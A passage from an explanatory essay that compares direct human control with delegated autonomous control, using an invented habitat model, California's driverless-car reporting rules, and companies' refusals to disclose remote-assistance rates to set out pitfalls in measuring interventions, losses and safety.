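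Long repairs also delay work on the faults queued behind them. About 1.2 of the 3.4 losses would happen even if the operator were always free, because the repair alone would take too long. The other 2.1 or so happen because the fault has to wait for the operator first. A second operator sharing the same queue would remove almost all of that waiting and cut the losses to about 1.3.

The modules could also gain time by switching to a safe mode when an automatic repair fails. One extra hour before permanent damage would cut delegated control's losses from 3.4 to about 0.3. The result therefore depends on the assumptions, and the next section gives a case where the ranking reverses.

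Whether the site gets more work done under delegated or direct control depends on how quickly it replaces lost modules. Under delegated control, faults take modules out of action for about 300 fewer hours, but the site loses about 2.7 more modules. Delegated control therefore gets more work done if replacements arrive immediately, but this advantage disappears once each replacement takes more than about 110 hours, or four and a half days.

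## Comparing direct and delegated control fairly

In the invented habitat, the fault rate and the definitions of interventions, hours and losses are the same in both modes. Neither is true for real operators, who decide for themselves what to count and publish, give people the hardest cases, and often see too few losses to tell whether a good record reflects a good system or luck.

### What counted as a disengagement

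For years, the closest thing to a public count of interventions in driverless cars came from California, where companies testing cars had to report how many miles the cars drove autonomously each year and how often the autonomous mode had to be disengaged. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement as turning off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car without a driver, it meant turning the technology off for the safety of the occupants or the public.

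In his letters to the seven driverless-vehicle companies, Markey (2026) compares one of these reports with a former employee's account. Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, or about one every 29,000 miles. Reuters reported in 2021 that an anonymous former Waymo remote operator had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. At that rate, one operator would exceed the company's reported total for the year in a single day. Markey says the reason for the gap is unclear.

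Both figures could be true. If a car has waited too long behind a parked lorry and an operator guides it around, that is an intervention, but nothing has failed and nobody was in danger, so the company wouldn't have had to report it. The operator may also have worked on cars outside California. We can't tell from these two numbers whether Waymo under-reported. Nobody has published how many miles the operator's cars drove, so 30 a day can't be converted into a rate per mile.

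Officials disagree about what the old rule covered. The committee's definition is limited to failures and safety, but the *Final Statement of Reasons* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies with identical cars could have filed very different totals if they read the rule differently. A company that told its test drivers to take over early, as a precaution, would probably have looked worse than one that told them to wait.

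The old reports also covered only cars with a testing permit. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025, and it didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under its deployment permit. All companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

### What California requires now

The DMV has dropped disengagement reports, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The rules it adopted in April 2026 require other data instead, and the DMV is phasing in some provisions.

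| Data | What the company reports | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and deployment |
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Those with a test driver |
| Hard braking | Each time a car slows by at least 3 metres a second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or higher | Testing only |
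| Distance | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

Companies must also report crashes under either permit. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal website, the duties depend on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

The immobilisation reports should be the most useful for measuring recovery. Each must give how many minutes the car was stopped before a person drove it, what the company tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. It must also record whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at once, which would reveal a common-cause failure like the San Francisco blackout. Until now, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV learned of these stops only from social media and the news.

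The definition still leaves out most of the stops during the blackout. City officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, but people moved only about 60 cars by hand. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives off on an agent's advice doesn't count as immobilised under the new rule.

Remote assistance doesn't appear in the new data either. If a driverless car requested help every mile and got a quick answer each time, its company could still have nothing to report. The DMV says commenters asked for the narrower system-failure measure to avoid over-reporting of routine events. That seems reasonable for a safety regulator, since a consistent count of serious failures is more useful than an inconsistent count of everything. California can now compare companies on their worst failures, but not on how much human labour their cars need under delegated control.

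A newer state law, Senate Bill 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when driverless cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and it requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). When the bill was before the legislature, it also limited how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor, CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports. Legislators would struggle to choose a sensible limit without knowing how often the cars request help.

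### Seven companies that kept their assistance rates private

Markey asked each company how often its cars used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions a person's input changed the car's plan. All seven refused to give the rate, citing several reasons. Markey's office argues that the companies are hiding how autonomous their cars are.

May Mobility's letter says that the rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading" because nobody has standardised these metrics. This is a fair objection to ranking the companies. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest manoeuvres that take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's agents also do simple jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean or occupied, and Tesla's riders can ask for help themselves. One session at May Mobility may therefore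 involve harder work than several at Waymo.

A company can still compare its own rate this year with last year's if it keeps the same definition. Because the system changes, each rate needs a date and a software version. May Mobility keeps a database of these interactions and searches it regularly to assess its agents. Without a standard definition, companies have reason to publish their own along with the rate.

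Waymo's letter says that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. Its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, so a raw count would exaggerate their dependence on people. That's a good reason not to use the raw count alone. But Markey also asked a question that avoids this problem, because it covers only sessions in which a person changed the plan, and Waymo refused to answer that too.

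Waymo's two reasons for refusing are also hard to reconcile. If the figures would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress, as Waymo says, they must indicate something about how well the system performs. Waymo also claims that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, which outsiders can't check without the rate.

Motional did give a figure, but only as a share of its remote interactions. About 90% of them involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% do now, which Motional presents as a sign of improvement. Suppose there were 100 interactions over some fixed distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same, the total over that distance has fallen to about 11. If the 90 stayed the same, the total has risen to 1,500. The first case is far more plausible, since Motional says its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles,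 but the shares alone are consistent with both.

The companies evidently have the data. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and it scores its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional measures how long its agents take to connect to a car and resolve the car's request, which is close to the response time Markey wanted.

Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle than measurement. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence, apply one definition and publish totals or broad bands. It could answer most of the questions with three rates: requests per 1,000 miles, requests that a person answered, and answers that changed what the car did. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance. Interiano offered to brief the senator's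 office on Aurora's operations if it protected the company's proprietary information, so at least some companies may accept confidential reporting.

A regulator would also need to decide where each record ends. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, so a record that ended at the first stop would have shown a successful emergency response. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

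### People get the hardest faults

Even with complete records and shared definitions, a comparison can go wrong because delegation changes which faults reach a person. The machine clears the faults it can and people handle the rest, so their repairs will look slow beside those of an equally skilled operator who handles every fault.

The habitat example has this problem because it assumes that the takeover causes the whole gap between a 20-minute escalated repair and a 10-minute repair under direct control. Suppose instead that the takeover adds no time and the modules pass on the hardest quarter of the faults, which would take 20 minutes in either mode. The easier three-quarters would then take an average of 6 minutes 40 seconds by hand, because the overall average under direct control is still 10 minutes (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6.67).

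| In 1,000 hours | All faults equally hard, slow takeover | Hardest quarter takes 20 minutes in either mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average repair, direct control | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Operator hours, direct control | 333 | 333 |
| Mean wait, direct control | 5 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Modules lost, direct control | 0.7 | 9 |
| Modules lost, delegated control | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The ranking reverses, because direct control now loses about nine modules while delegated control loses the same number as before. The operator under delegated control still gets 500 faults that take 20 minutes each, but the operator under direct control gets those same hard faults and another 1,500 easy ones. About four of the nine lost modules have only an easy fault, which they would have repaired themselves under delegated control. They run out of time, mostly while waiting behind long repairs.

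The two versions of direct control have the same average repair time and total operator hours, so a manager who saw only those figures couldn't tell which version was true. The full records would differ, because the standard deviation of repair times would be 10 minutes in the first version and about 13 in the second.

A real site would probably fall somewhere in between. The two modes lose about the same number of modules if the hardest quarter takes about 16.5 minutes by hand. Delegated control therefore saves modules if at least two-thirds of the extra ten minutes comes from the difficulty of the faults and the rest from the takeover, and loses modules if the takeover's share is larger. The comparison is confounded because the difficulty of a fault affects both which mode handles it and how the case turns out.

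A site could separate the two causes by running the automatic repair software in the background while the operator works by hand. The software would receive the same readings and record what it would have done, without doing it. The site could then compare manual repair times for the faults the software would have escalated with repair times for real escalations. The method is imperfect because the software might wrongly predict that its own repair would have worked.

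Matching cases by their conditions also makes comparisons fairer. Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Using the same areas removes one difference, but traffic, weather, time of day and type of road could still differ. The comparison is with people driving from inside their cars, so it doesn't show whether remote drivers would do better or worse.

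### What would have happened without the intervention

When an operator intervenes, nobody sees what the machine would have done on its own. An operator who stops a robot just before a wall may have prevented a crash, or the robot may have been about to turn. Either case is logged as one intervention. In a simulator, however, researchers can rerun the trial without human help, as they did in the tunnel experiment.

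Outside a simulator, researchers can replay the recorded scene and let the software continue from the moment before the person stepped in. The sidewalk robot study did something similar with recorded streets. A replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs, because the pedestrians and cars in the recording can't react to what the robot does differently.

Waymo may have a better source of evidence, because its cars usually settle a question before the human agent replies. If agents finished some of those answers anyway, the company could count how often the answer differed from what the car had already done, and check which was right. This would compare the agent and the car on the same question at the same moment. It would probably overstate the cars' ability, though, since the questions cars settle quickly are likely to be the easier ones.

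### Work that the operator count leaves out

A company can reduce the number of interventions by moving the work to people it doesn't count as operators. If Motional's remote staff can't resolve a situation, the company may send field workers to the car. Waymo has a specialist team that arranges towing. After the San Francisco blackout, firefighters and police did some of this work, though they weren't employed by any of the companies.

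Motional turns path plans that its remote staff have reviewed into training data, so that its cars will need less help in future. That's a sensible use of the data, but part of the fall in operator time then comes from engineers' work, which operator time doesn't include.

Waymo calls its remote agents a relatively small part of the staff supporting its fleet, who also include mechanics, electricians and the professional drivers who validate its technology. A comparison should count only the work that differs between the two modes, so it should leave out mechanics, for example, because a remotely driven taxi would need them as well.

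At the habitat, delegated control saves 167 operator hours in every 1,000 under the original assumptions, but loses 2.7 more modules. If replacing a lost module took 62 hours of human work, the replacements would use up the whole saving. An engineer who spent 28 hours a week maintaining the repair software would also use it up, since 1,000 hours is about six weeks. However, the engineer's work could serve many sites, while each site has to replace its own modules. Delegated control may therefore seem to take more human work than direct control in a trial at one site, but less across a hundred sites.

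### When chance decides

Survival is the hardest of the four measures to compare because losses are rare. Under the original assumptions, delegated control loses about five times as many modules as direct control. Even so, if the losses are independent, about one in eight trials with 1,000 hours in each mode would show delegated control losing no more modules than direct control. The real chance is probably a little higher, because one very long repair can cause the site to lose several modules at once, which makes the totals vary more.

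The site would have to run each mode for roughly 4,500 hours, or about six months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a site with fewer faults would need years.

In about half of all 1,000-hour trials, direct control would lose nothing. A record with no losses doesn't mean there is no risk, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how large the risk could still be. If each case has a chance *p* of ending in a loss, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is about:

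3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 2,000 faults with no losses, the habitat's managers could be 95% confident only that the loss rate is below 3 in 2,000. That allows up to three losses in 1,000 hours, nearly as many as delegated control's average of 3.4. A perfect record under direct control would therefore be only weak evidence of which mode is safer.

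Nuro told the senator that its cars had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 570,000 miles, and the count of zero depends on how Nuro assigns fault. Motional says that its remote assistance has never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss, but the rule can't be applied because Motional doesn't say how many times it has given assistance. Its record would mean very little if it covered only a thousand sessions, though it would be reassuring over a million.

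### How to run a fair trial

The best way to deal with most of these problems is to assign each fault to a mode before anyone knows how hard the fault is. At the habitat, the researchers could write two schedules of faults, matched for difficulty, and trigger the faults in real or simulated modules. Half the operators would face schedule A under direct control and schedule B under delegated control, and the other half would do the reverse. Half of each group would start with direct control. Every fault would then occur in both modes, and no operator would see the same schedule twice.

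The random order matters because people improve with practice, and practice may explain some of the gains in NASA's Deep Space Habitat trials. The people running the trial should also hide the schedule from whoever is helping the operators, a precaution missing from the undersea life-support study.

| Rule | At the habitat | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the same faults in both modes | Two matched schedules that the operators swap | One mode gets the easier faults |
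| Randomise the order | Half of each group starts with each mode | Practice looks like an effect of the second mode |
| Train operators in both modes | Everyone practises until their repair times level off | The less familiar mode looks worse |
| Include overload and a lost link | A dust storm, and an hour with no contact | Delegated control escapes its worst case, and so does direct control |
| Charge takeovers to the mode that caused them | A failed automatic repair counts against delegated control, even if a person finishes it | Failures move into the other mode's record |
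| Count everyone's time | Include engineers, field staff and people replacing modules | Work disappears when it changes hands |
| Publish every recovery time | Give the full list, including unresolved faults | An average hides the slow recoveries that lose modules |

Comparisons of direct and delegated control need a clear rule for classifying crashes that follow a takeover. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, NHTSA found that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. The system had treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The car wasn't driving itself at the moment of impact, so a simple log could record the crash under manual control. Medical researchers avoid a similar mistake by grouping patients by the treatment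 they were assigned, even if they later switched.

Researchers should report the results of the overload and link-loss tests separately. If they include a dust storm on one day in five, the average result will depend on that choice, but a real site might have one storm a year. Separate results let each site weight storms by how often it expects them.

The communication link needs to be the same in both modes. Steinfeld and colleagues warn that delay, uneven delivery times and limited bandwidth can distort a comparison, as can a robot's processing time and the operators' training, motivation and stress. They also recommend recruiting people with a broad range of expertise when the eventual users won't be roboticists. Testing only the engineers who built the modules would probably underestimate takeover time.

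Researchers should analyse the results by operator. If 20 people each handle 100 faults, the 2,000 repair times come from only 20 people, and a slow operator will delay every fault in the queue. Treating all 2,000 times as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is, the same weakness as in the tunnel study.

A trial of this kind can still only include faults that its designers know about, and those are also the faults that engineers are most likely to have designed the machine to repair. This biases the trial towards delegated control. People outside the design team could choose some of the faults, and the site could keep logging real ones after the trial, but neither removes the bias completely.

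### Common metrics and combined scores

Researchers have tried to agree on shared measures for at least 20 years. Steinfeld and colleagues proposed a set in 2006 that divided robots' work into navigation, perception, management, manipulation and social tasks, but they doubted that any single set could cover every application. Many fields solve this problem by having everyone attempt a standard task. For rescue robots, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a test arena.

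One of their proposed measures, effectiveness, is the share of the mission that the system completes with the autonomy it was designed to have. If designers intend a robot to be fully autonomous but a person has to intervene 20% of the time, the robot is 80% effective.

The habitat's delegated control would get different scores under different measures. The modules clear 75% of faults without help, so they are 75% effective by number of faults. The operator spends 17% of the time on repairs, so the modules are 83% effective by operator time. The operator works on any one module less than 1% of the time, so by that measure the modules are over 99% effective. If the designers had intended the modules to pass on one fault in four, the modules would be 100% effective, with no change to how they work.

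A deeper problem with combining all four measures into a single score is that someone has to decide how much each one is worth. Steinfeld and colleagues mention a score used at the rescue arena, which is victims found minus penalties. Under that rule, a team that finds five victims and gets two penalties ties with a team that finds three and gets none. This counts one penalty the same as one victim, which many people would dispute if the victims were real.

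Under the original assumptions, delegated control saves 167 hours of repair work and 300 hours of module downtime, but loses 2.7 more modules. If the habitat's managers convert everything into operator hours, the better option depends on how many operator hours they assign to an hour of downtime and to a lost module.

| Value of one module working for one hour | Delegated control scores better if a lost module costs less than |
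|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 operator hours |
| 1 operator hour | 173 operator hours |
| 5 operator hours | 618 operator hours |

Given the same measurements, the managers will probably choose delegated control if each module is a cheap greenhouse that a robot can replace, and direct control if each one holds the only copy of a year's experiments. Publishing only a combined score for each type of control, say 82 and 74, would build one set of priorities into the weights, and a reader with different priorities couldn't reweight the results without the separate figures.

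Sometimes one mode is better on every measure, so managers don't need to weight the measures against each other. In the version of the habitat where the hardest faults take 20 minutes in either mode, delegated control needs fewer interventions and operator hours, responds faster on average, recovers faster even from the hard faults (24 minutes against 27), and loses fewer modules. Delegated control is therefore better whatever weights the managers choose, as long as they have counted everyone's work.
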